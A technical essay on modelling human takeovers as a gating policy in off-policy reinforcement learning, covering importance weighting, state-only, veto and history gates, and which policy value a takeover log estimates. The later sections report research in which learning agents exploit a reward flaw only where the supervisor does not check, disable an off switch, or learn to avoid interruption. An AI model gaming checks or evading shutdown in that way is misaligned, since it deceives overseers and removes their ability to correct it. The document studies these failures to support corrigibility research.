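# Modelling Human Takeovers as a Gating Policy in Off-Policy Learning

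## Off-policy learning when a person can take over

Reinforcement learning studies how a machine can learn from rewards which actions to take. Off-policy learning uses data collected under one way of acting to estimate how well a different way would do. Often the data come from a machine under human supervision. For example, a safety driver may grab the wheel of a test car, or a remote operator may stop a delivery robot at a street crossing. The log then contains a mix of the person's actions and the machine's.

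One way to learn from such a log is to treat it as the output of a single policy that combines the machine, the person, and a gate that determines which of them is in control at each step. The gate is the person's decision to take over. Standard off-policy methods apply if we know how that decision depends on the situation, but finding this out is the main difficulty.

### States, actions, rewards and value

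In reinforcement learning, the learner is called the agent. At each time step, the agent observes the state s of its surroundings and takes an action a, then receives a numerical reward r and observes a new state. For the delivery robot, the state might include the traffic and the colour of the light. Its actions are to go or to wait, and its reward is higher when deliveries are prompt and safe. A single step is called a transition, a sequence of transitions is a trajectory, and a trajectory from start to finish is an episode.

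A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards from some step onwards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. In an example from Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. The value of a policy in a state is the expected return from starting there and following the policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards.

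These definitions usually assume that the current state and action determine the probabilities of what happens next, however the agent reached that state. A setting with this property is a Markov decision process (MDP). The assumption is less likely to hold here than usual, because a human supervisor may well see things that the robot's sensors miss.

### Estimating one policy from another's data

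The behaviour policy, b, generated the data, and the target policy is the one whose value is to be estimated. Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, describe the difficulty as a mismatch of distributions, because the available samples come from b instead of the target policy.

The experiments used a target policy that chooses the first of two actions 80% of the time and the second 20%. In one condition, the behaviour policy chose each action half the time. As a simple example, suppose there is one state and one step, and the first action gives a reward of 1 and the second gives 0. The target policy's expected reward is then 0.8, but the logged rewards average 0.5 however long the log is, because the behaviour policy chooses the first action less often than the target policy does.

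The cure is to count each logged reward more or less heavily, according to how much more or less often the target policy would have taken that action. The algebra is one line. Multiply and divide by b inside the sum that defines the target policy's expected reward:

Σₐ target(a | s) · r(s, a) = Σₐ b(a | s) · [target(a | s) / b(a | s)] · r(s, a)

The right-hand side is an average over data from b, with each reward multiplied by the importance weight, which is the ratio in square brackets. In the example, this weight is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for the first action and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for the second, so the corrected average is 0.5 × 1.6 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0 = 0.8.

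The division makes sense only if b is above zero wherever the target policy's probability is above zero. Sutton and Barto call this condition coverage in their textbook chapter *Monte Carlo Methods*. If the behaviour policy never takes an action, weighting cannot make up for the missing data about it.

Over a whole trajectory the weights multiply. The probability of a trajectory is a product of two kinds of factor, the policy's probability of each action and the environment's probability p of each next state. In the ratio of target to behaviour, the environment's factors appear above and below the line and cancel:

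Πₖ [target(aₖ | sₖ) · p(sₖ₊₁ | sₖ, aₖ)] / Πₖ [b(aₖ | sₖ) · p(sₖ₊₁ | sₖ, aₖ)] = Πₖ target(aₖ | sₖ) / b(aₖ | sₖ)

So one can correct the return of an entire delivery without a model of how traffic behaves, but the correction depends on having the right probabilities for b.

Products of ratios can become very large. In the second condition that Precup and colleagues tested, the behaviour policy reversed the target policy's odds and took the first action only 20% of the time, so the weights are 4 for the first action and 0.25 for the second. An episode of ten first actions in a row has a weight of 4¹⁰, or about a million. The target policy would produce it roughly once in nine episodes, and the behaviour policy once in ten million. The estimate is too low until such an episode occurs, and then that episode dominates it.

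One partial remedy is to weight each reward only by the ratios up to the moment it arrived, since later choices cannot have affected it. Another is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes, which is called weighted importance sampling. This method is biased in small samples. With a single episode, for example, its estimate is that episode's raw return, whatever the weight. The bias shrinks as data accumulate, and *Monte Carlo Methods* strongly recommends the method in practice because its estimates vary much less.

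The textbook chapter also rightly mentions learning from a human expert's data as a natural use of off-policy learning, but it skips over a difficulty. Precup and colleagues point out that importance weighting needs a behaviour policy that is known, depends only on the current state, and is given as explicit action probabilities. They add that all three conditions may fail for complex agents. All three are also in doubt when a person can take over the controls. Precup and colleagues also offer a method, tree backup, that doesn't need the behaviour policy and uses its current value estimates for the actions not taken.

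### A log with two controllers

A takeover occurs at a step when the human, not the agent, controls the executed action. A simple takeover log has one row per step, with the state, the executed action, the reward, the next state and a mark z, which is 1 if the human was in control and 0 if the agent was. The agent has a policy π, and the human, once in control, has a policy h. The action the agent proposed can differ from the executed one, for example when a robot was about to go and the operator made it wait. Together, π, h and the gate determine the probabilities of the executed actions. These probabilities form the mixture policy, which is the behaviour policy b of the log.

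*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives a small example of what goes wrong when the log is read as the agent's own record. A warehouse robot can stay inside and sort boxes, for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in, for a reward of 1, because carrying is more important. But it rains half the time, and when it rains a human has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, and the robot gets no reward for the trip. A trip outside therefore earns a reward of 0.5 on average, so a robot that learns from this record learns to stay inside and sort boxes, even though people's priorities haven't changed.

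(The example works if one compares job with job. Going outside is a separate step with a reward of 0 in their diagram, and if every step takes equally long, two steps of sorting pay 1.2 against 1 for a trip, so sorting would win even in a dry country.)

The figure of 0.5 is the average reward per trip under the robot and its supervisor together. Importance weights can correct it to give the value of the robot's own policy. Once outside, the robot left to itself would always carry, but the log shows carrying on half of the trips and a shutdown on the other half. The weight is therefore 1/0.5 = 2 for carrying and 0 for the shutdown, and the corrected average is 0.5 × 2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 × 0 = 1, as the task's designers intended. This correction requires knowing that the human steps in half the time, and it requires a log that records the shutdown as the executed action. If the rainy rows read "carry,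 reward 0" instead, the log shows carrying on every trip, so both weights are 1 and the estimate is still 0.5.

Deleting the interrupted trips also gives the right answer in the warehouse, because rain affects all trips alike and the remaining ones are a fair sample. But Orseau and Armstrong warn in a footnote that deletion is likely to introduce a bias of its own, and they point to a worked example, which the post *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* sets out. In that example, if we ignore the discount factor, action a is worth 1/3 from the start state and action b is worth 1/2, so b is better. Action a leads to a fork. Whenever the agent takes one of the branches, it is interrupted and the whole episode is deleted. In every remaining episode that began with a, the agent took the other branch, which is worth 2/3. Action a now looks better than b, and an agent that acts on this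 will be interrupted more often than before.

More data doesn't remove the bias, because the deleted episodes are always of the same kind. The bias can persist even when interruptions on that branch are very likely rather than certain. Human supervisors tend to step in when things are going badly, so a real takeover log probably resembles the fork example more than the rain example.

### The interruption operator

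Orseau and Armstrong neither delete anything nor alter what the agent observes. They treat an interruption as a temporary change of the agent's policy. An interruption scheme in their sense has three parts: a function I, which gives a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the situation calls for an interruption; a cap θ, also between 0 and 1, which may change over time; and an interruption policy π_INT, which might make the robot stop or step back from a cliff. In an MDP, the interruption operator turns the agent's policy π into

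INT_θ(π)(a | s) = θ·I(s)·π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ·I(s))·π(a | s)

With probability θ·I(s) the agent follows the interruption policy, and otherwise it follows its own. In a more general version, the function I can depend on the whole history. θ stays below 1 because an agent that is always interrupted in a certain situation may never learn what to do in it, but it rises towards 1 as learning goes on.

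The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Armstrong was an associate, presented the paper as a contribution to corrigibility, the study of agents that don't resist correction by their operators. The agent should learn to act as though it will never be interrupted again. That goal differs from estimating values from a log, but the formula still applies because it describes a policy with two controllers and a switch.

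The authors acknowledge a resemblance to the options framework, which Sutton, Precup and Singh set out in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (1999). An option is a course of action that lasts for a while, such as opening a door. It consists of a set of states in which it can start, a policy to follow, and a stopping condition. The interruption scheme has counterparts of the first two but no stopping condition, because it makes a new random draw at every step to decide whether to interrupt. People don't usually supervise like that. An operator who takes control of the robot in the middle of a crossing will probably keep it until the far kerb, which is closer to an option. Sutton and colleagues note that when options last several steps, the action at a given moment depends on which option is running, and so, in general, on the past as well as the current state.

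Armstrong's follow-up, *Off-policy Monte Carlo agents with variable behaviour policies*, shows how much this matters for importance weights. Its behaviour policy follows the target policy with probability 1 − θ and another policy with probability θ, choosing independently in each state. The weighted estimates converge to the correct values if θ stays below a fixed bound less than 1 and the target policy has some chance of reaching every state and action. They can fail to converge if θ approaches 1 too fast over the episodes, even though every possible episode keeps occurring.

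The independence is essential. In an appendix, Armstrong considers two successive states in which the target policy would earn 1 each. The other policy steps in at each state with probability one half, but always at exactly one of the two. No episode then earns the total of 2 that the target policy would earn on this route, even though θ is only 0.5. The log covers each of the target policy's actions separately, but never both in sequence. A supervisor who intervenes once and then relaxes could produce a log with the same gap.

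For Orseau and Armstrong, θ·I is the probability that the agent is interrupted once somebody has pressed the red button. They say explicitly that it is not the probability that the human presses it. They treat θ and I as parts of the agent, which its designers specify, and the operator's signal as one possible input to I. They do not model when or why a person presses the button.

Interpreting the gate as the human's decision is therefore a further step, which the paper supports only with the algebra. The designers of an interruptible agent can look up θ·I, but no one can look up the probability that a tired operator will stop the robot at a given crossing on a given evening.

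### Where the word "gating" comes from

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger, a method for training a learner to copy an expert. A learner trained only on the expert's own runs does badly after its first mistake, because it reaches states the expert never visited. DAgger lets the learner act some of the time and records what the expert would do in the states that come up. While collecting data, it can use the mixture βπ* + (1 − β)π̂, in which the expert π* chooses the controls a fraction β of the time and the learner π̂ chooses the rest. The experimenter sets β, usually starting at 1 and then reducing it.

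In *HG-DAgger* (2018), Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues called this weighted coin toss a "gating function" and replaced it with a person. They say the term comes from hierarchical reinforcement learning, where a higher-level controller hands control to one sub-policy or another. They replaced the coin toss because human drivers rely on feeling the car respond, and when control switches at random, the steering seems to lag and they start to drive differently. In their road tests, the expert took over by turning the steering wheel, kept control for as long as seemed necessary, and gave it back by pressing a button.

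Kelly and colleagues treat the human gate as deterministic, with the person in control whenever the car is outside the set of states that person considers safe. They do not need takeover probabilities for imitation because they train only on what the expert did while in control. But if the gate really is deterministic, the agent never acts in the unsafe states, so a log used to estimate the agent's value lacks coverage there except where the human happens to do what the agent would have done. Their notation also gives the expert the full state and the learner only a partial observation of it, so a log of what the learner observed may omit what prompted the person to take over.

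## The mixture policy and three kinds of gate

People rarely react exactly the same way twice, so a gate that describes a person usually has to be a probability. Researchers have made this probability depend on the state alone, on the state and the agent's proposed action, or on the recent past. Each choice produces a different mixture policy, even with the same agent and human.

The delivery robot at the crossing can show the differences in numbers. It stands at the kerb and can go, which pays 1, or wait, which pays 0.4. The agent proposes "go" with probability π(go) = 0.8. The operator, once in control, goes with probability h(go) = 0.2. Left alone, the agent is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88. The operator alone would be worth 0.52, so by these rewards the operator is too cautious. (The operator may of course know something that the rewards leave out.)

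### State-only gates

A state-only gate g(s) is the probability that the human controls a step in state s, whatever the agent proposes there. The mixture policy has the same form as Orseau and Armstrong's interruption operator, with g in place of θ·I and h in place of the interruption policy:

b(a | s) = g(s)·h(a | s) + (1 − g(s))·π(a | s)

The second term uses π for the steps where the agent keeps control. This is correct only if keeping control is independent of what the agent proposed.

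If the operator takes control a quarter of the time, b(go) = 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.65. The logged rewards then average 0.79, which is neither the agent's value nor the operator's.

This form fits an operator who takes control at a random quarter of crossings as a spot check, or always takes control near a school. It also fits someone who reacts to the traffic without knowing what the robot is about to do.

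Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, use the formula to analyse a "student" policy that learns under the guard of a "teacher". In their experiments the teacher is another trained policy, and their gate is always 0 or 1. They consider a simple rule in which the teacher takes over when the student gives too little probability to the actions the teacher would choose. But if a cautious teacher would stay behind a slow car, it takes over every time the student starts to overtake, and the student never gets past.

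Their own method, Teacher-Student Shared Control (TS2C), compares values instead. The teacher takes over only if letting the student choose the next action would lower the expected return by more than a set margin, assuming the teacher drives from then on. With the operator as teacher at the crossing, the student's choice would raise the expected reward from 0.52 to 0.88, so the operator would never take over under this rule. A person who takes over there a quarter of the time is following a different rule.

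Both rules average over the actions the student might take in the state, so the gate depends on the student's policy but not on the particular action it proposes at that step. The gate therefore changes as the student learns, and a log that spans the training needs a separate g for each version of the student.

### Veto gates

Many supervisors object to what the robot is about to do, not to the situation it is in. Let I(s, a) be the probability that the human rejects the proposal a in state s. The executed action can then be a in two ways. The agent may propose a and the human let it pass, which has probability π(a | s)(1 − I(s, a)). Or the agent may propose anything at all, and the human reject it and then choose a. The total probability of a rejection is

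G(s) = Σₐ′ π(a′ | s)·I(s, a′)

and adding the two routes gives

b(a | s) = π(a | s)·(1 − I(s, a)) + h(a | s)·G(s)

*Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) gives this formula. In its method, HACO, a person watches a simulated car and takes over with the steering wheel or a pedal. The paper defines I as a yes-or-no indicator, but the derivation also works if I is a probability. *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula for the human-supervised phase of its driving method.

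Suppose the operator at the crossing rejects half of the "go" proposals and none of the "wait" proposals. Then G = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and b(go) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.48.

The steps that the agent keeps no longer reflect its policy. Of all steps, it keeps 60% and goes on 40%, so it goes on two thirds of the steps it keeps. It proposes "go" 80% of the time, but the operator rejects some of those proposals. Matching the takeover rate is therefore not enough to get b right. A state-only gate with g = 0.4 has the same takeover rate but wrongly gives b(go) = 0.56, and that error carries over into value estimates. The two formulas agree if the operator rejects every action with the same probability, because G and I then both equal g.

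There is something odd about the example, though. The operator rejects "go", takes control, and then goes anyway a fifth of the time. That can happen, for instance if the operator wants to check the road first. But the formula assumes that the human's choice doesn't depend on which proposal the human has just rejected, and that will often be false. An operator who never repeats a rejected action would give b(go) = 0.4 instead of 0.48. To allow for this, one can replace h(a | s)·G(s) with

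Σₐ′ π(a′ | s)·I(s, a′)·h(a | s, a′)

where the human policy now depends on the rejected proposal a′ as well. The price is a separate human policy for each proposal.

A veto gate fits best when the robot announces each action and a person can block it. I think it fits driving less well. In HACO's pseudocode, the person decides by observing the current state. Li, Peng and Zhou also report a delay between a faulty action and the takeover, so the agent may already be correcting itself when the human grabs the wheel. In that case, the human overrides a different action from the one they objected to, and the gate depends on the agent's past actions.

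### History gates

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, let both the gate and the human policy depend on a recent history τ, which consists of the last few states and actions, including the current state. The mixture policy is

b(a | s, τ) = g(τ)·h(a | τ) + (1 − g(τ))·π(a | s)

The agent still responds only to the current state.

Their own gate measures progress. It compares the value V* of the current state with the value of the state k steps earlier, where V* comes from a reference policy that they trained for the task:

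g(τ) = α if V*(sₜ) − V*(sₜ₋ₖ) < δ, and β otherwise

Here δ is the least progress that counts as satisfactory, and α is the probability of human control when progress is below δ. The paper uses this form because people in its study tended to step in when the robot stalled. At the crossing, such an operator might help a robot that has hesitated through two green lights, but not one that has just arrived in the same traffic.

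Whether a gate is state-only therefore depends on what the state includes. An operator who reacts to the time spent at the kerb has a state-only gate if the state includes that time. If it doesn't, some visits logged as the same state have different takeover probabilities.

A history gate doesn't by itself invalidate importance weighting. Orseau and Armstrong note in a footnote that a gate that depends on the past doesn't break the Markov assumption, because it affects the policy and not the environment. The traffic probabilities still cancel out of the weights. A history gate does take more work, because b needs a value for each history instead of each state.

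### Who holds control

The history in Q-OIL's formula contains states and actions, but not who chose the actions. This matters because taking over and handing back are separate decisions. An operator may need a strong reason to take over but then keep control well after that reason has gone, so the best predictor of human control at one step may be human control at the previous step.

Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, make this explicit. In their model, the choice of controller depends on the current state and on the previous controller. They add the previous controller to the state, and the enlarged problem is again an ordinary MDP. Their switching rule is deterministic and an algorithm learns it, but the same step works for a person's gate. If z⁻ is the previous value of z, then

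b(a | s, z⁻) = g(s, z⁻)·h(a | s) + (1 − g(s, z⁻))·π(a | s)

The human takes over from the agent with probability g(s, 0) and hands control back with probability 1 − g(s, 1).

Suppose the robot spends many steps at the kerb in unchanged traffic. At each step the operator takes over with probability 0.1 if the agent controlled the previous step, and hands back with probability 0.3 if the operator did. In the long run the operator controls 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 25% of the steps, as with the state-only gate, and "go" again makes up 65% of the executed actions. But the probability of "go" is 0.74 just after a step under the agent and 0.38 just after a step under the operator, so using 0.65 throughout would give the correct long-run average but the wrong probability at each step.

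The patterns of control differ too. With persistence, the operator takes control from the agent 7.5 times per hundred steps and keeps it for 3.3 steps on average. With an independent draw at every step, the operator takes control about 19 times per hundred steps and keeps it for 1.3 steps on average. *LazyDAgger* (2021) counts the time spent on switching separately from the time spent in control, because both burden the supervisor. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues also penalise each switch.

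Designers often build persistence into the gate. In *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), software calls the supervisor when a state is too unfamiliar or the estimated risk of failure is above a threshold. It returns control only when the robot's action is close to the supervisor's and the risk is below a second, stricter threshold. When the state is familiar and the risk lies between the two thresholds, whoever already has control keeps it, so a function of the state alone can't describe this gate.

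The rules can also differ in kind. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, let a human in control hand it back only if both sides agree. When the machine is in control, a human's attempt to take over always succeeds if the machine has asked for it, and otherwise succeeds with probability p, which they call the override propensity. They leave calibrating p on real operators to future work.

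Sometimes the persistence is in the hardware. In *I3L*, Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026) built a system for household robots in which the operator takes over by touching a grip. The sensor's threshold for release is 60% of its threshold for touch. After the operator lets go, the software keeps the human in control for another 0.3 seconds on one robot and 0.5 seconds on another, so that a brief loss of contact doesn't end the takeover. Both robots run at 30 steps a second, so each takeover ends with 9 or 15 steps that count as human control although nobody is touching the grip.

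A constant handback probability implies that a takeover is equally likely to end at every step, however long it has lasted. When Teegavarapu and colleagues simulate supervisors, they instead draw each takeover's duration from the lengths they observed in people. The chance of a handback then depends on how long the human has been in control, so the state has to include that time as well as the previous controller.

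Persistence also changes how to read a veto. Once the human is driving, they may keep overriding the agent's proposals, but most of these overrides are not new objections. Li, Peng and Zhou allow for this in training by penalising the agent only for the first step of a takeover. A reasonable mixture policy for such a supervisor uses the veto formula when the agent had control at the previous step, and the formula with g(s, 1) when the human had it.

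### Cases that test the definition

Blended steering doesn't fit the definition of a takeover, because neither side alone controls the executed action. Suppose the agent steers 10° left around an obstacle and the human steers 10° right. A gate of one half sends the car left half the time and right the other half. An equal blend of the two commands sends it straight into the obstacle every time.

Li, Peng and Zhou write the executed action as I·a_h + (1 − I)·a_n, where a_h is the human's action, a_n is the agent's, and I is either 0 or 1. The formula therefore always selects one of the two actions, although it looks like a blend. If I were a fraction, b would be the distribution of a weighted sum of the two actions, and none of the gate formulas would hold. Banik and Hovakimyan accordingly restrict their framework to systems in which only one side is in control at a time.

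Real systems can do both. When an operator takes over the larger robot in I3L, the commands move gradually from the policy's to the human's over two seconds. Neither z = 0 nor z = 1 describes the roughly 60 steps in this transition, so they need a separate model.

An emergency stop counts as a takeover as long as the log records "stop" as the executed action. If the stop also ends the episode, there is no handback to model, and the log contains nothing about what would have happened next. Li, Peng and Zhou object that people can't instantly end and reset an episode in the real world. Someone still needs to move a robot stopped in the middle of the road, so the stop may be only the first step of a longer takeover.

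The learner's record can also differ from what happened. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021), a backup policy guides the robot to safety when the agent proposes something too risky, but the learner receives a record in which the proposal led to a reward of −1 and a state that it can never leave. This teaches the agent to avoid such proposals, and the paper proves guarantees for the method. But the record describes a different task, in which the intervention is part of the environment. The mixture policy describes the original log, before this conversion.

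If the human takes over and does exactly what the agent would have done, it is still a takeover, because the definition concerns who is in control and not whether the action changed. At the crossing, such cases make up 8% of all steps under both the state-only gate of 0.25 and the veto gate. Counting only steps where the proposed and executed actions differ would therefore put the takeover rate at 17% instead of 25% under the state-only gate, and at 32% instead of 40% under the veto gate.

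With automatic filters, it helps to distinguish what decides to switch from what then acts. In the system of Wagener and colleagues, software does both. The veto formula applies, with the backup policy in place of h, but no human is involved, so there is no takeover. The filter always rejects the same proposals, so the data never include their outcomes. The system's guarantee reflects this gap, because its bound on how far the learned policy falls short of a comparison policy grows with the probability that the filter would have overridden the comparison policy.

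In *ThriftyDAgger*, software decides when a person takes over. *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy* also uses a software gate, a trained agent that decides when to switch control and learns from people's feedback on its requests. Software gating has a large practical advantage because the designers can compute the gate's decision instead of estimating it, at least if the person responds promptly when called.

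### How far takeovers shift the visited states

Takeovers also change which states the robot reaches, and so which states the log contains. Xue and colleagues bound this shift. They describe the states a policy visits by a distribution d, which weights a state t steps into the episode by (1 − γ)γᵗ, so that early states count more and the weights sum to 1. They measure the distance between two distributions as the sum of the absolute differences, written ‖·‖₁, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have no state in common.

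The proof starts from a known result, which says that policies with similar action probabilities visit similar states:

‖d_b − d_π‖₁ ≤ γ/(1 − γ) · E‖b(· | s) − π(· | s)‖₁

The average E is over the states that b visits, which are the states in the log. For a state-only gate, b − π is equal to g·(h − π), so

‖d_b − d_π‖₁ ≤ γ/(1 − γ) · E[g(s)·‖h(· | s) − π(· | s)‖₁]

Xue and colleagues write the right-hand side as βγ/(1 − γ) · E‖h(· | s) − π(· | s)‖₁. Here β is the takeover rate, with each state weighted by how much the human and agent policies disagree there, so takeovers in states where both have the same action probabilities add nothing.

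The bound is often too loose to be informative. At the crossing, the distance between h and π is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. If every state were like that, with g = 0.25 and γ = 0.99, the bound would be 99 × 0.25 × 1.2 = 29.7, although the distance it bounds can't exceed 2. Xue and colleagues use γ = 0.99 and set their thresholds to keep the average intervention rate below 5%. With the crossing's disagreement, a 5% rate gives a bound of 5.9, and the bound falls below 2 only if takeovers make up less than about 1.7% of steps.

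With a veto gate, b − π is no longer a multiple of h − π. The distance between b and π in a state is then at most 2G(s), because the veto removes probability G(s) from the agent's actions and adds the same amount back through the human's. At the crossing, the limit is 0.8 and the actual distance is 0.64, compared with 0.3 for the state-only gate.

The true shift can be large even when takeovers are rare. Suppose the robot alone would always stay on the main street. At each step there, the operator takes over with probability 0.05 and turns it into a side street. The robot never returns to the main street, and the operator never intervenes again. With γ = 0.99, side streets get 83% of the weight in the log, so the distance is 1.66, which is exactly the bound. Takeovers account for only 0.8% of the weighted steps, but the shift is large because a single takeover keeps the robot on side streets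 from then on.

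## Which policy is being valued

The same takeover log can help estimate the value of the agent acting alone, the current agent with its supervisor, or a new agent with the same supervisor. The gate plays a different role in each case, and confusing these three values can make a worse policy look better.

### Three values at one crossing

With the veto gate at the crossing, the operator rejects half of the "go" proposals, and 48% of the executed actions are "go". The logged rewards therefore average 0.48 × 1 + 0.52 × 0.4 = 0.688. This average estimates the present agent's value under supervision without weights or a gate model, and it will still hold next month if the agent, the operator and the traffic stay the same.

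The agent alone is worth 0.88. To get this value from the lower average in the log, we have to correct for the gate with importance weights of 0.8/0.48 = 1.67 for "go" and 0.2/0.52 = 0.38 for "wait". The agent's value alone is the relevant one if the supervisor will eventually leave, as the safety driver of a test car is supposed to.

Suppose a new agent proposes "go" only half the time. Without the operator, its value would be 0.7. The same operator vetoes a quarter of its proposals, so b(go) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.30 and its supervised value is 0.58. The gate is now part of both the policy we want to evaluate and the policy that produced the log, so it affects the numerator and denominator of each weight. The weights are 0.30/0.48 for "go" and 0.70/0.52 for "wait".

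Testing the agent without the supervisor measures the agent's own value directly, if such a test is safe. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, trained a robot hand while an operator could take over with a foot pedal. They then tested it with the pedal disabled and the operator present only for emergency stops. Such a test may be unsafe for a delivery robot among cars, in which case its operators have to estimate the agent's value from the log.

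### Virtual and empirical policies

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) gives a formal setting for these distinctions. Its modified-action Markov decision process extends an ordinary MDP with a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent's policy is π. Langlois and Everitt call π the virtual policy and the resulting probabilities of executed actions the empirical policy. For a supervised robot, the virtual policy is the agent policy and the empirical policy is the mixture policy b.

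State-only gates and veto gates fit this definition, and so does a history gate if the state includes the relevant history. The definition also covers damaged motors and a supervisor who inspects a neural network's internal activity before letting it act.

What a learning algorithm makes of the modifications depends on a small detail of its update rule. Suppose the robot executes action a in state s, receives reward r and reaches state s′. The algorithm then moves its estimate Q(s, a) a little way towards a target. Three possible targets are:

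- Q-learning: r + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)
- Virtual Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), with a′ drawn from the agent policy π
- Empirical Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action executed next

(Sarsa takes its name from the sequence state, action, reward, state, action.)

The gate doesn't appear in the first two targets. A takeover changes which action is executed, and therefore which estimate the algorithm updates. But in an MDP the reward and the next state depend only on the state and the executed action, regardless of who chose it, so the algorithm learns as much about waiting when the operator chooses "wait" as when the agent does.

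Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the optimal action values of the unmodified task, provided that every action in every state keeps occurring. Virtual Sarsa converges to the same values if the agent's policy π also comes to choose the action with the highest estimate. If π stays fixed, the virtual target gives the value of π acting alone.

Empirical Sarsa uses the next action taken, whether the agent or the human chose it. For a fixed agent and gate, its values are therefore the action values of the mixture policy and describe the supervised system.

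Using these values to choose proposals is a problem because Q(s, a) is the value of executing a, and the supervisor may prevent that. At the crossing, executing "go" is worth 1, but proposing it is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.76, because the operator rejects half of these proposals and then earns 0.52 on average. An agent that picks the action with the highest Q accounts for later takeovers but ignores the one its next proposal may cause. Langlois and Everitt also show that this way of choosing actions sometimes has no consistent solution for the algorithm to converge to.

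A small simulated task shows the differences. The agent chooses whether to work in simulation or in reality, though 10% of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. Completing the task honestly gives a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward gives 1 and 3. Before any real task, a supervisor simulates the agent's policy. If the agent would exploit the flaw in simulation, the supervisor makes it abort the real task, for a reward of −3.

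Q-learning and virtual Sarsa both learned to choose reality and try the exploit, and the supervisor stopped them every time, for an average reward of −2.6 per episode. Empirical Sarsa learned to choose simulation, where nobody checks, and exploit the flaw there. An evolution strategy, which compares whole policies by their total reward, learned to be honest in simulation and exploit the flaw in reality, for an average reward of 2.7.

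The method that did best under supervision did so by deceiving the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable here despite their low rewards, because their behaviour makes the flaw obvious.

### Which methods need a gate model

The need for a gate model depends on both the value and the method:

| Method | Value it estimates | What it needs besides states, executed actions and rewards |
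|---|---|---|
| Average of logged returns | Present agent, supervised | Nothing |
| Empirical Sarsa | Present agent, supervised | Coverage of the actions to be valued |
| Q-learning | Best policy without supervision | Coverage of every action |
| Virtual Sarsa with π fixed | Agent alone | π, and coverage of its actions |
| Importance weights on executed actions | Agent alone | π, coverage, and b, usually from a gate model |
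| Importance weights on executed actions | New agent, supervised | Both agent policies, coverage, the gate and the human policy |
| Importance weights on proposed actions | New agent, supervised | Both agent policies, coverage, and a record of every proposal |

The last row may be surprising, since the new agent's supervised value depends on the gate. But if the log contains the agent's proposals, we can weight those instead of the executed actions. The probability of a logged step is then the agent's probability of making the proposal times the probability of everything that followed, including the human's response. The second factor is the same for both agents, so it cancels in the ratio, as the traffic does.

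At the crossing, the weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for a "go" proposal and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for a "wait" proposal. The logged rewards average 0.76 after "go" proposals and 0.4 after "wait" proposals. The corrected average is therefore 0.8 × 0.625 × 0.76 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 0.4 = 0.58, which can be calculated without estimating a takeover probability.

This method treats the operator as part of the environment. It fails if the operator responds to the agent's whole policy, like the supervisor who simulates the policy in advance, because the operator then responds differently to the same proposal from the two agents.

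Q-learning doesn't need to know the gate's probabilities, but it does need the gate to let each action through often enough to estimate its value. The proofs that it converges given coverage assume a table with a separate entry for each state and action, and unlimited data. In a finite log, the estimate for an action that the operator nearly always blocks is based on a handful of cases. Having the agent occasionally try random actions is the usual way to get coverage, but it doesn't guarantee coverage here because the operator can override those actions too.

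### When avoiding supervision pays

Including the gate in the value can reverse the ranking of two policies. Orseau and Armstrong prove this with a two-state example and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, the agent can stay put for a reward of 0.9 or move to the second state for a reward of 1. In the second state, its preferred action also has a reward of 1, but an interruption forces it to take another action with a reward of 0.

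Without interruptions, the policy that moves on receives a reward of 1 at every step, so with a discount factor of 0.5 its value is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. If the probability of interruption in the second state is 0.5, the first step still gives 1, but the second gives 0.5 on average, which discounting halves to 0.25. The later steps would add 0.5 in total if no further interruptions occurred, so the value is below 1.75. Higher interruption probabilities reduce it further.

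The policy that stays in the first state earns 0.9 at every step, for a value of 1.8. The supervisor never interrupts it, so its value is the same with or without supervision. Moving on has a value of 2 for an agent acting alone, which makes it the better choice there, but staying is better under this supervisor.

Ordinary Sarsa, the empirical kind, therefore learns to stay put, while Q-learning learns to move on. Orseau and Armstrong's fix, "Safe Sarsa", is virtual Sarsa because it draws the next action in the target from the agent's own policy.

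Given their aim, 2 is the right value, but ignoring modifications isn't always desirable. Langlois and Everitt tested the same algorithms on two grid tasks. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent unless it first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves are random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the switch.

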